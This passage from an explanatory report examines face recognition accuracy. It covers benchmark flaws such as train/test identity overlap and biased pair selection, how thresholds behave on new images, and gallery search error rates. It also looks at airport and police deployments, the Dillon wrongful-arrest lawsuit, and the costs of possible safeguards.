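The mugshot test may be slightly harder because its makers drew equal numbers of impostor pairs from within each of four groups (African-American and Caucasian men and women), while the two people in an LFW impostor pair often differ in sex or race. Looser pairing might have removed a few of the 11 mugshot errors. But up to seven of LFW's errors could come from mislabeled photographs, and correcting those labels would lower LFW's error count.

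LFW's scores no longer support the claim that uncontrolled capture reduces accuracy, at least at the lenient threshold this protocol uses. They don't refute it either, because networks make so few errors on both tests that a small difference would be undetectable.

LFW is also an unusually easy sample of wild photographs. *Subtasks of Unconstrained Face Recognition* (Leibo, Liao and Poggio, 2014) describes a similar collection of 13,661 web pictures of 400 people, assembled without the face detector that had kept most turned heads out of LFW. The software of the time did worse on this collection than on LFW, although both were "in the wild".

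### People the network has already seen

A network may score higher on a test if it was trained on pictures of the same people. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, searched the training collection MS1MV2 for people from LFW. Software found the two most similar training pictures for each test picture, and human annotators checked all 24,000 pairs. They found 2,009 of the people in the LFW test, or 47%, in the training set. For 384 of the test pictures, the training set contained the same photograph or a near copy.

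The overlap is greater for celebrities. The first Goldilocks version reports that MS1MV2 contains all 388 people in AgeDB-30 and 499 of the 500 in CFP-FP, the test that pairs front views with profiles.

To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues trained four kinds of network on two versions of MS1MV2, one without the overlapping people and one that kept them, with corrected labels, and left out others instead. Removing the overlap lowered mean accuracy by 0.03 percentage points on LFW and 0.13 on CPLFW, or about 2 and 8 pairs in 6,000. Mean accuracy also fell by 0.12 points on CFP-FP and 0.06 on AgeDB-30.

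The bias seems real but small. All four methods lost a little accuracy on average over the five tests, and in the companion paper all six methods lost a little on the tests that share LFW's people. The exact sizes are less certain, partly because one method, UniFace, accounts for about three quarters of the loss on CPLFW. When the overlapping people kept their original, partly wrong labels, the average difference on CPLFW disappeared, so some of the apparent benefit of overlap may come from cleaner training data.

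These results also show that overlap with MS1MV2 explains little of why networks score almost five points higher on CFP-FP than on CPLFW. Nearly everyone in CFP-FP appears in MS1MV2, compared with less than half of the people in LFW, but removing the overlapping people from CFP-FP lowers accuracy by only about a tenth of a point.

The final version of Goldilocks also plays down another possible leak. In a ten-fold test, the same person may appear both in the nine folds that set the threshold and in the fold being scored. The first version reported that this overlap raised accuracy by about 0.2 points on Hadrian and Eclipse, and said that folds with no people in common were necessary. The final version reports little effect, as one would expect when the nine folds set only one number, the threshold.

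### Overlap at strict thresholds

Small changes in balanced accuracy can hide large changes at a strict FMR. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) quote a range of 0.04 to 1.01 points for the effect of overlap on balanced accuracy, then measure the effect of overlap at the thresholds that security systems use. They trained a network on WebFace42M and tested it on MS1MV3, another training collection. They found that 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 were also in WebFace42M.

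They left the network unchanged and removed those people from the test.

| FMR | Increase in FNMR after removing overlapping people |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.3 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.9 times |

Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. Dai and colleagues attribute the increase to the threshold. Training separates the people in the training set from one another, so the highest impostor scores among them are unusually low. A threshold set from those scores is too low for strangers, and more genuine pairs pass than would pass in real use. The effect grows as the false match rate falls because the threshold then depends on fewer and more extreme impostor pairs.

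The factor of 13.9 is probably far too large for most published results, since few tests have nearly nine in ten of their people in the training set. The people left after the removal may also be more obscure and have worse pictures than those removed, because they appear in one huge celebrity collection but not in an even larger one. Random removal doesn't control for that.

For IJB-C, the overlap is much smaller. WebFace42M was meant to exclude everyone in IJB-C, but the audit still flagged 14.3% of the people in IJB-C as overlapping. A human check of 100 flagged cases confirmed 69.2%, which implies a true overlap of about 10%. Dai and colleagues also estimate that, at an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000, IJB-C's 15.6 million impostor pairs are equivalent to only 2.7 million independent pairs. Fewer than three false matches would be expected from that many pairs, which is another reason to give little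 weight to IJB-C results at that FMR.

Celebrities make up much of both the web test sets and the web training sets, so correcting for this overlap would tend to widen the accuracy gap between portraits and wild photographs, especially at strict thresholds.

### Whose faces are in the test

The mix of people in a test set can also change the score, even under the same capture conditions. Wu and colleagues used software to estimate the race and sex of the faces in LFW, CFP-FP and AgeDB-30, and found that all three sets are predominantly white. A high average score on these sets is therefore weak evidence of accuracy for other groups.

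Racial Faces in-the-Wild, a set of web pictures, has 6,000 pairs for each of four groups. In *Deep face recognition with clustering based domain adaptation*, an ArcFace network without adaptation scored 94.78% on white faces, 90.48% on Indian faces, 86.27% on Asian faces and 85.13% on African faces. It made nearly three times as many errors on African faces as on white ones. The difference of almost 10 points between those two groups exceeds the gap between LFW and CPLFW in the 15-network comparison. The network was modest and had a small training set, so current networks could show a smaller difference. The pictures of the four groups may also differ in quality.

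The order is different on Eclipse, where accuracy ranges from about 65% for Caucasian women to about 96% for African-American men. This gap may come from how the makers of Eclipse chose the pairs, rather than from the software having great trouble with Caucasian women in mugshots.

The candidate pairs came from the brightest and darkest pictures of each group. The 1,000 hardest genuine pairs and 1,000 hardest impostor pairs were kept, and these were later reduced to 750 of each. The first version gives the size of each pool.

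| Group | Pictures to choose from | Candidate genuine pairs | Share represented by the hardest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian women | 157,025 | 7,000 | 14% |
| Caucasian men | 21,366 | 3,870 | 26% |
| African-American women | 20,630 | 2,098 | 48% |
| African-American men | 15,481 | 1,808 | 55% |

The shares are approximate because the makers also limited age gaps and repeated pictures before the final choice, but pairs from the hardest seventh of a pool will still be more extreme, on average, than pairs from the harder half. The same applies to impostor pairs. After the makers narrowed each group to its brightest and darkest pictures, Caucasian women still had about six times as many pictures at each extreme as African-American men, and so about 37 times as many possible impostor pairs.

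Within each sex, the Caucasian group had the larger pool and the lower accuracy, which is consistent with an effect of pool size. But pool size doesn't explain the difference between the sexes, because accuracy was lower for African-American women than for African-American men even though their pools were similar in size. Hairstyle, make-up or the use of one threshold for all four groups could contribute.

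The results on random mugshots set an upper bound on the accuracy differences between groups for ordinary pairs. Each group supplies 1,500 of the 6,000 pairs, and no network made more than 13 errors in total. Even if all 13 fell on one group, that group's accuracy would be about 99.1%. Most of the 31-point spread on Eclipse must therefore come from how the pairs were selected. Differences between groups could still matter at stricter thresholds, but this test can't measure them. Drawing the same number of candidates from each group, or choosing pairs by brightness without looking at their scores, would give a fairer comparison on Eclipse.

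### When only the camera or the pose changes

A good test of capture conditions keeps the people, the stored portraits and the threshold fixed and changes only the new picture. SCface comes close, with one passport-style portrait of each person and pictures from surveillance cameras at three distances. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* used 44 people to set one threshold for all distances, at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, and then tested 43 others.

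At close range, the deeper ArcFace network rejected none of the genuine pairs. At the longest distance, where a face is about 20 pixels high, it rejected about 65%, and two of the other three networks rejected more than 90%. The false match rate stayed close to its target. Failed face detection can't explain the rejections, because the researchers had marked the eyes by hand. Nobody had picked the pairs for difficulty. With only 43 people the percentages are rough, but wrong identity labels, look-alikes or a different mix of people can't plausibly explain a rise from 0% to 65%.

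*Peepers & Pixels* separately tested ArcFace at a stricter threshold. ArcFace classified at least 95% of pairs correctly when the eyes were 10 or more pixels apart, but only 26.6% when they were 5 pixels apart. At 5 pixels, it also got most of the impostor pairs wrong. Resolution seems to have little effect on accuracy until a face becomes very small, when accuracy falls sharply.

*Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* used a similar design for pose, comparing frontal portraits with new pictures taken at set angles. The deeper ArcFace network rejected no genuine pairs at 45 degrees and about 35% at a full profile. Some of that increase may come from alignment, because the network's developers hadn't explained how to crop a profile. The network's FNMR was only about 1% for sunglasses, scarves and changes of expression.

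The choice of threshold also affects the error rates, which fell sharply when the researchers allowed a separate threshold for each head angle, much as LFW-style tests do for each test set.

The gap that remains after these checks comes mainly from very small faces, near-profile views and faces partly outside the frame. NIST's kiosk images also contribute, although bystanders' faces may account for some of those errors. There is only weak evidence of a large capture effect for sharp news photographs of people roughly facing the camera. Algorithms now achieve as high a balanced accuracy on random pairs of such photographs as on random pairs of mugshots, and wrong names could explain most or all of the error floor of nearly 3% in NIST's wild test. Testing whether a smaller gap remains at an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000 would require comparing the two kinds of picture with checked names, equally similar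 strangers and people whom no network had seen in training.

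## What the gap implies for use in uncontrolled settings

An airport or bank that plans to verify faces needs to know how many people its system will wrongly refuse or accept. A published error rate predicts this only under four conditions, and few sites meet them all. The photographs and the people in them must be similar to those in the test, the threshold must have the same effect, and the site must count failed captures in the same way.

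### What a benchmark figure assumes

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) simulated boarding for flights out of the United States, where a camera at the gate can replace the boarding pass. They searched real pictures of departing travellers against galleries of 420 people. An algorithm that NEC submitted in October 2018 was broadly the best of its year on mugshots and was still in the top five in 2021. On the airport pictures it missed 1.29% of travellers, while a Microsoft algorithm submitted one day earlier missed 0.71%. An airline that chose the NEC algorithm for its mugshot ranking would therefore have missed nearly twice as many travellers as it would have with the Microsoft one.

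Because similar strangers match more often, a site where most users come from one country can have a higher false match rate (FMR) than a test with travellers from a hundred countries.

Failed captures are easy to overlook because they leave no image to test. On visits to airports in June 2019, a member of the NIST team saw cameras that failed to take a picture, or took one only after the passenger stepped away and came back. Airline staff also sent some passengers to a manual check. Grother and colleagues suggest that staff may do this because a passenger looks too tall or too short for the camera, or to speed up boarding.

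The error rate also depends on how a site counts retries and travellers it fails to photograph. Suppose 102 travellers arrive and the camera never photographs two of them. The system rejects four of the other 100, who all try again, and three of them succeed. The error rate is 4.8% of searches (5 of 104), 1% of the travellers who were photographed, or 2.9% of everyone who arrived. NIST's tests on stored images measure the first rate, but an airline probably cares most about the last.

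### Moving a threshold to new images

A threshold that gives a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000 on portraits may give a different rate on other pictures. Grother's charts show both the FMR and the false non-match rate rising as the head turns. Grother also gives an example in which a face picture of only 32 by 24 pixels scores high against a stranger's. Grother and colleagues call threshold calibration imprecise. System owners start with the vendor's recommended threshold, then refine it with tests on stored images or with records from the working system.

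Suppose a hypothetical site handles 10,000 attempts a day, 9,900 of them genuine and 100 by impostors, and scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.10. Genuine pairs average 0.761 on portraits and 0.704 on kiosk pictures, while impostor pairs average 0.05 on portraits and 0.10 on kiosk pictures.

| | Portraits | Kiosk pictures, portrait threshold | Kiosk pictures, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
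| Threshold | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.526 |
| FMR | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| FNMR | 0.22% | 1.1% | 3.78% |
| Genuine users refused per day | 22 | About 110 | 374 |
| Average time between successful impostors | 1,000 days | 120 days | 1,000 days |

The FNMRs of 0.22% and 3.78% are close to the best results in NIST's 2026 tests on mugshots and kiosk pictures, respectively. NIST sets a new threshold for each kind of picture, so its kiosk results correspond to the last column. The middle column applies to a site that keeps its portrait threshold. Such a site would refuse fewer people than in NIST's kiosk results but accept eight times as many impostors as it intended. The owner might not notice the extra impostors, because complaints come from customers who are refused.

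The change also raises the share of refusals that are mistakes. With portraits, the system refuses about 22 genuine users and 100 impostors a day, so 18% of the people it refuses are genuine. With kiosk pictures and the new threshold, 79% are genuine. Staff who find that four out of five refusals are mistakes will probably start letting refused people through.

### Searching a gallery

If a system searches a gallery for someone who isn't enrolled, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N enrolled faces is

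1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ.

At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, it rises as follows.

| Enrolled faces | Average false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 19 million | 190 | Practically 100% |

With the FMR of 1 in 12,000 from the kiosk example, the chance of at least one false match in a search of 10,000 enrolled faces would be 57% instead of 9.5%. Real comparisons aren't independent, since a blurred picture may resemble many people. This concentrates the false matches in fewer searches but doesn't change the average number per search.

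A system can use a stricter threshold for a larger gallery, but then it misses more of the people it should find. In the boarding simulations, Grother and colleagues allowed a false match in 0.03% of searches for people who weren't in the gallery. The best algorithm missed 0.13% of travellers with 420 people enrolled and 0.61% with 42,000, the size they used to model an airport security line.

### Three kinds of test

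The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795, distinguishes three kinds of test. In one, the technology test, testers run software on stored images, as NIST does. They can compare hundreds of algorithms on identical pictures and measure very low false match rates, but they learn nothing about cameras or queues. Grother and colleagues point out that their results can't help an airline choose a camera, because they don't know which cameras took their pictures.

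In a scenario test, volunteers use complete products in a laboratory set up like the real site. The testers know who each volunteer is, so they can count false accepts and false rejects. They can also record failed captures and measure delays. But budgets limit the number of volunteers, and people who have agreed to take part in a test may hold still for longer than travelers in a hurry.

In an operational test, testers observe the working system in use. This is the only one of the three tests that includes the actual lighting, staff and customers, but the testers may not know who was in front of the camera, and their presence can change how people behave. The test can also reveal errors that nobody planned to measure. In 2019, the NIST observer saw gate cameras accidentally photograph airline staff and match them to passengers.

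### Selfies and identity documents

The most informative recent scenario test is the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran in 2025 at a test facility in Maryland. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, 1,632 volunteers took part in the first track, in which systems from 16 vendors compared a selfie with the portrait on an identity document.

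Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of the 16 systems met all of DHS's minimum requirements and five met its stricter goals. One of the five, from Paravision, had an FNMR below 0.08% and an FMR below 1 in 10,000. Three other vendors' systems rejected more than half of the genuine pairs.

All the systems faced the same task, so uncontrolled capture can't by itself explain why their FNMRs ranged from under 0.1% to over 50%. Taking the selfie caused little trouble, but some systems failed to find and crop the portrait on the document. A DHS researcher suggested that wrong settings or trouble processing the images might explain some of the high FNMRs. A technology test that supplies ready-made face images would miss these failures.

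DHS also compared volunteers with strangers from the same demographic group. This raised the FMR 11-fold on the median system, and only seven of the 16 systems kept it at an acceptable level. In the kiosk example, an 11-fold increase would mean a successful impostor about every 90 days instead of every 1,000. Shufti, another of the five vendors that met the goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 1 in 5,000, although its FMR for strangers in general was below 1 in 10,000.

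The test is too small to rank the leaders reliably. One person in 1,632 is 0.06%, so the difference between an FNMR of 0.08% and one of 0.2% could be due to two people. DHS's volunteers were also cooperating and could see themselves on the phone's screen, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate verification would be with a street camera.

### Police tests and police searches

UK police use face recognition mainly to search for an unknown person after a crime. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, reports a test of the Cognitec software then used to search the Police National Database. The database holds custody photographs from forces across the country. The test used pictures of 401 actors, extras and police cadets, and searched a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs.

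With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The next table shows the laboratory's results with a threshold. The last three columns show how often a search for a person who wasn't in the gallery still returned somebody.

| Threshold | Right person found | False candidate, everyone | False candidate, Black women | False candidate, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
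| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The real database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which makes it about 100 times as large as the test gallery. If each comparison went wrong as often as in the test, a threshold of 0.85 would produce a false candidate in roughly a fifth of searches for people who are not in the database, compared with 0.2% in the test. The real share could be quite different, because the test gallery had equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups.

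The laboratory describes its aim as measuring performance "in an operational setting", but it classes the work as a technology test. Its pictures were better than many that police have to use. The eyes were about 200 pixels apart, every face was in focus, and photographers retook pictures that were blurred or showed closed eyes. Light and background varied in most of the pictures, and pose also varied in the selfies. The test is therefore good evidence that uncontrolled light does little to reduce accuracy when the picture of the face is large and sharp, but weak evidence about accuracy on frames from a shop's security camera. The laboratory also warns that changes in image quality may require a different threshold.

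Records from actual searches are less encouraging. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs ordered a stricter threshold in 2024, after a laboratory review found bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

The fall in candidates has two possible explanations, both awkward for the police. If most of the lost candidates were strangers, the old setting had been producing mainly false leads. If many were the right person, real pictures must score far lower than the laboratory's, where the system still found 91.9% of people at the strictest threshold in the table. Comparing the number of confirmed identifications before and after the change would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

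In Scotland, police searched the database with 3,813 pictures from security cameras, crime scenes and similar sources in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025). Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes the low match rate to the custody photographs, a "sizeable portion" of which were unusable for face recognition. Police take these photographs themselves, so image quality can be poor even where capture should be controlled. But some of the people in the search pictures were probably never in the database, so no software could have found them.

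The software was also old. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The National Physical Laboratory ran the same test on the intended replacement, from Idemia. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of thresholds at which the software found every person and returned no false candidates. With 401 people, a perfect result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.7%, by the rule of three. The test also had no blurred pictures, so it doesn't show how the software would perform on them.

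Live recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, has produced some of the best figures from real-world use. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's cameras in 2024–25 were correct, and they led to 962 arrests. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, or about one in 330,000. Counts from live use can't show how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. A high threshold could produce the same record while missing most of the people the police wanted.

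### A wrongful arrest in Florida

In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. Police arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, but prosecutors later dropped the charges. Dillon is now suing with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Most of what follows comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives Dillon's side of a case that no court has decided.

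The sheriff's office in Jacksonville ran a grainy surveillance picture of the suspect through face recognition software, which listed Dillon as a possible match. An investigator there told the Jacksonville Beach officer in charge that Dillon was a "93% match", according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). The officer then showed a lineup that included Dillon's photograph to a witness who had not seen the crime, and the witness picked Dillon.

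The software gave a stranger's face a high score. The poor picture may have contributed, but nobody has published a search with a sharper one. It isn't clear that the software malfunctioned. A search with no threshold always returns the most similar faces in the database, and if the real suspect isn't there, every one of them is wrong. A Florida system available to the sheriff's office held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so it probably contained many strangers who resembled the suspect.

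People made the other errors. The complaint says that the officer treated the result as a near-certain identification, although the "93%" was only a similarity score. The lineup added little evidence, because the software had picked Dillon for looking like the suspect. Police usually choose the other photographs in a lineup for their resemblance to the candidate, so the candidate tends to look most like the real offender. A witness who then picks the candidate is repeating the software's mistake, so the choice does not confirm the match.

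According to the complaint, the officer also left evidence out of the application for an arrest warrant. A search of licence-plate cameras had found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area around the date of the crime, and the suspect was said to be a regular customer of the restaurant. Better software might have kept Dillon off the list, but it wouldn't have corrected the omissions in the warrant application.

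The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face recognition results, and says that police used a photo lineup in more than half of them. Fifteen is a minimum, since cases become known mainly when somebody sues or talks to a reporter. Nobody has counted how many searches American police have run, so the figure doesn't give an error rate either.

### The dispute over deployment

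Supporters of wider use can point to progress. Five vendors met DHS's goals with ordinary phones, and Idemia's software made no mistakes on selfies and outdoor pictures. In the boarding simulations, seven algorithms from 2020 and 2021 correctly matched at least 99.5% of travellers on the first attempt, using webcam pictures with turned heads and strong backlighting. The procedures that face recognition replaces also have weaknesses. Grother and colleagues note that a stowaway can find or steal a paper boarding pass.

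Supporters also argue that safeguards catch most of the remaining errors. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that everyone who uses the Police National Database receives training, and a spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that trained officers review every result before acting on it. As of November 2025, UK forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of that database, after more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog.

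Critics say the high accuracy figures come from pictures, software and users unlike those in the field. Labeled Faces in the Wild carries a warning against using it to vet commercial products. Britain was still searching its national database in 2025 with software from 2020. After the threshold reversal, Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only to people who accept its biases. The lack of reported wrongful arrests is limited reassurance, because nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

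The safeguards have also failed in practice. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some investigators didn't know that a search result is only a lead that needs further enquiries. Others had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

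The two sides are partly arguing about different uses. The supporters' best evidence comes from people who face a camera and can try again, or from live cameras that police position themselves. The critics' best evidence comes from searches using whatever picture is available from a crime. Several products now seem accurate enough for the first kind of use, provided that the buyer tests the complete system and offers another way to verify identity. The good laboratory results don't justify much confidence in the second, because the tests left out the blurred, partly hidden faces that cause problems. Testing the Idemia software on real police pictures of people whose identities are known for certain would do more to settle the question than another perfect score on sharp pictures.

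### Remedies and their costs

Where a site controls the camera, improving image capture is usually the first thing to try. Some airport cameras in the boarding study took a picture without waiting for the passenger to look straight ahead, which saved time but gave the software an image of a turned head. If waiting for a frontal view took two more seconds per person, boarding 420 people through one gate would take 14 minutes longer, so an airline might reasonably prefer a few more errors.

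An authority can also store more photographs of each person. With an average of six earlier photographs per traveller instead of one, the best algorithm in the boarding simulations missed 0.02% of travellers instead of 0.13%. Storing more means keeping photographs for longer, and it doesn't help with first-time visitors.

Quality checks with retakes work well when the person is still there. In the kiosk example, 374 genuine users fail each day. Suppose half of them succeed on a second attempt, a retake lasts 10 seconds and a manual check lasts two minutes. The retakes then take about an hour a day, and manually checking the remaining 187 people takes more than six hours. Without retakes, the manual checks would take more than twelve hours. But retakes also give each impostor a second chance, which can nearly double the number who succeed. Software that looks for masks and printed photographs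 also wrongly refuses some genuine users.

A detective can't ask the suspect in a security video to look up, so the equivalent safeguard is to refuse to search with a picture below a set quality. Some crimes will then yield no lead. According to the complaint, Jacksonville Beach's written policy had no such limit and gave no guidance on how to judge a picture.

Setting the threshold using local pictures corrects the hidden rise in false matches, but it takes a lot of data. Comparing 1,000 local users with one another gives 499,500 impostor pairs. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, only about five would score above the threshold, so a few look-alikes or mislabelled pictures could shift where it is set. The correction also increases refusals of genuine users, from 110 to 374 a day in the kiosk example. UK police chiefs dropped their stricter threshold within about a month because it produced fewer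 leads.

A site can test accuracy on its own images by sending observers to record what happens at the gate, or by giving a laboratory those images and the exact software the site uses. Grother and colleagues recommend both methods to border authorities. NIST had planned a test of the second kind for airport departures in 2019, but it did not take place, partly because of the pandemic.

With 1,000 genuine attempts, a site could measure an FNMR of 3.78% to within about 1.2 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish it from 0.22%. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 5,600 attempts, each by someone whose identity the testers have confirmed by other means. The site should repeat the test after every major software update, because a new version may score the same pictures differently. Retesting is a recurring expense, but a site that keeps old software to avoid it gives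 up the improvement in accuracy.

Police and governments mention human review more often than any other safeguard, but it may be the least reliable. According to the ACLU's complaint, professional face examiners make errors about 30% of the time on average in simulated search tasks. Reviewers also see only the faces that the software found most similar, so any strangers among them are the hardest to rule out by eye.

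Evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as an alibi, phone records or a vehicle's location, helps more. Police policies often require it already. Jacksonville Beach's policy treated search results as leads only. According to another lawsuit, so did the policy in Florence, Kentucky, where a detective allegedly relied on face recognition alone to identify a man as a cheque-fraud suspect. In November 2026, a federal judge let that suit proceed and ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports.

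Under a more specific rule in Detroit and Indiana, police may not arrest someone based only on a search result and a photo lineup. The rule makes investigators spend more time on each lead, and some guilty people will probably escape arrest because no other evidence turns up. But it would have stopped police from treating the lineup in Dillon's case as independent confirmation.
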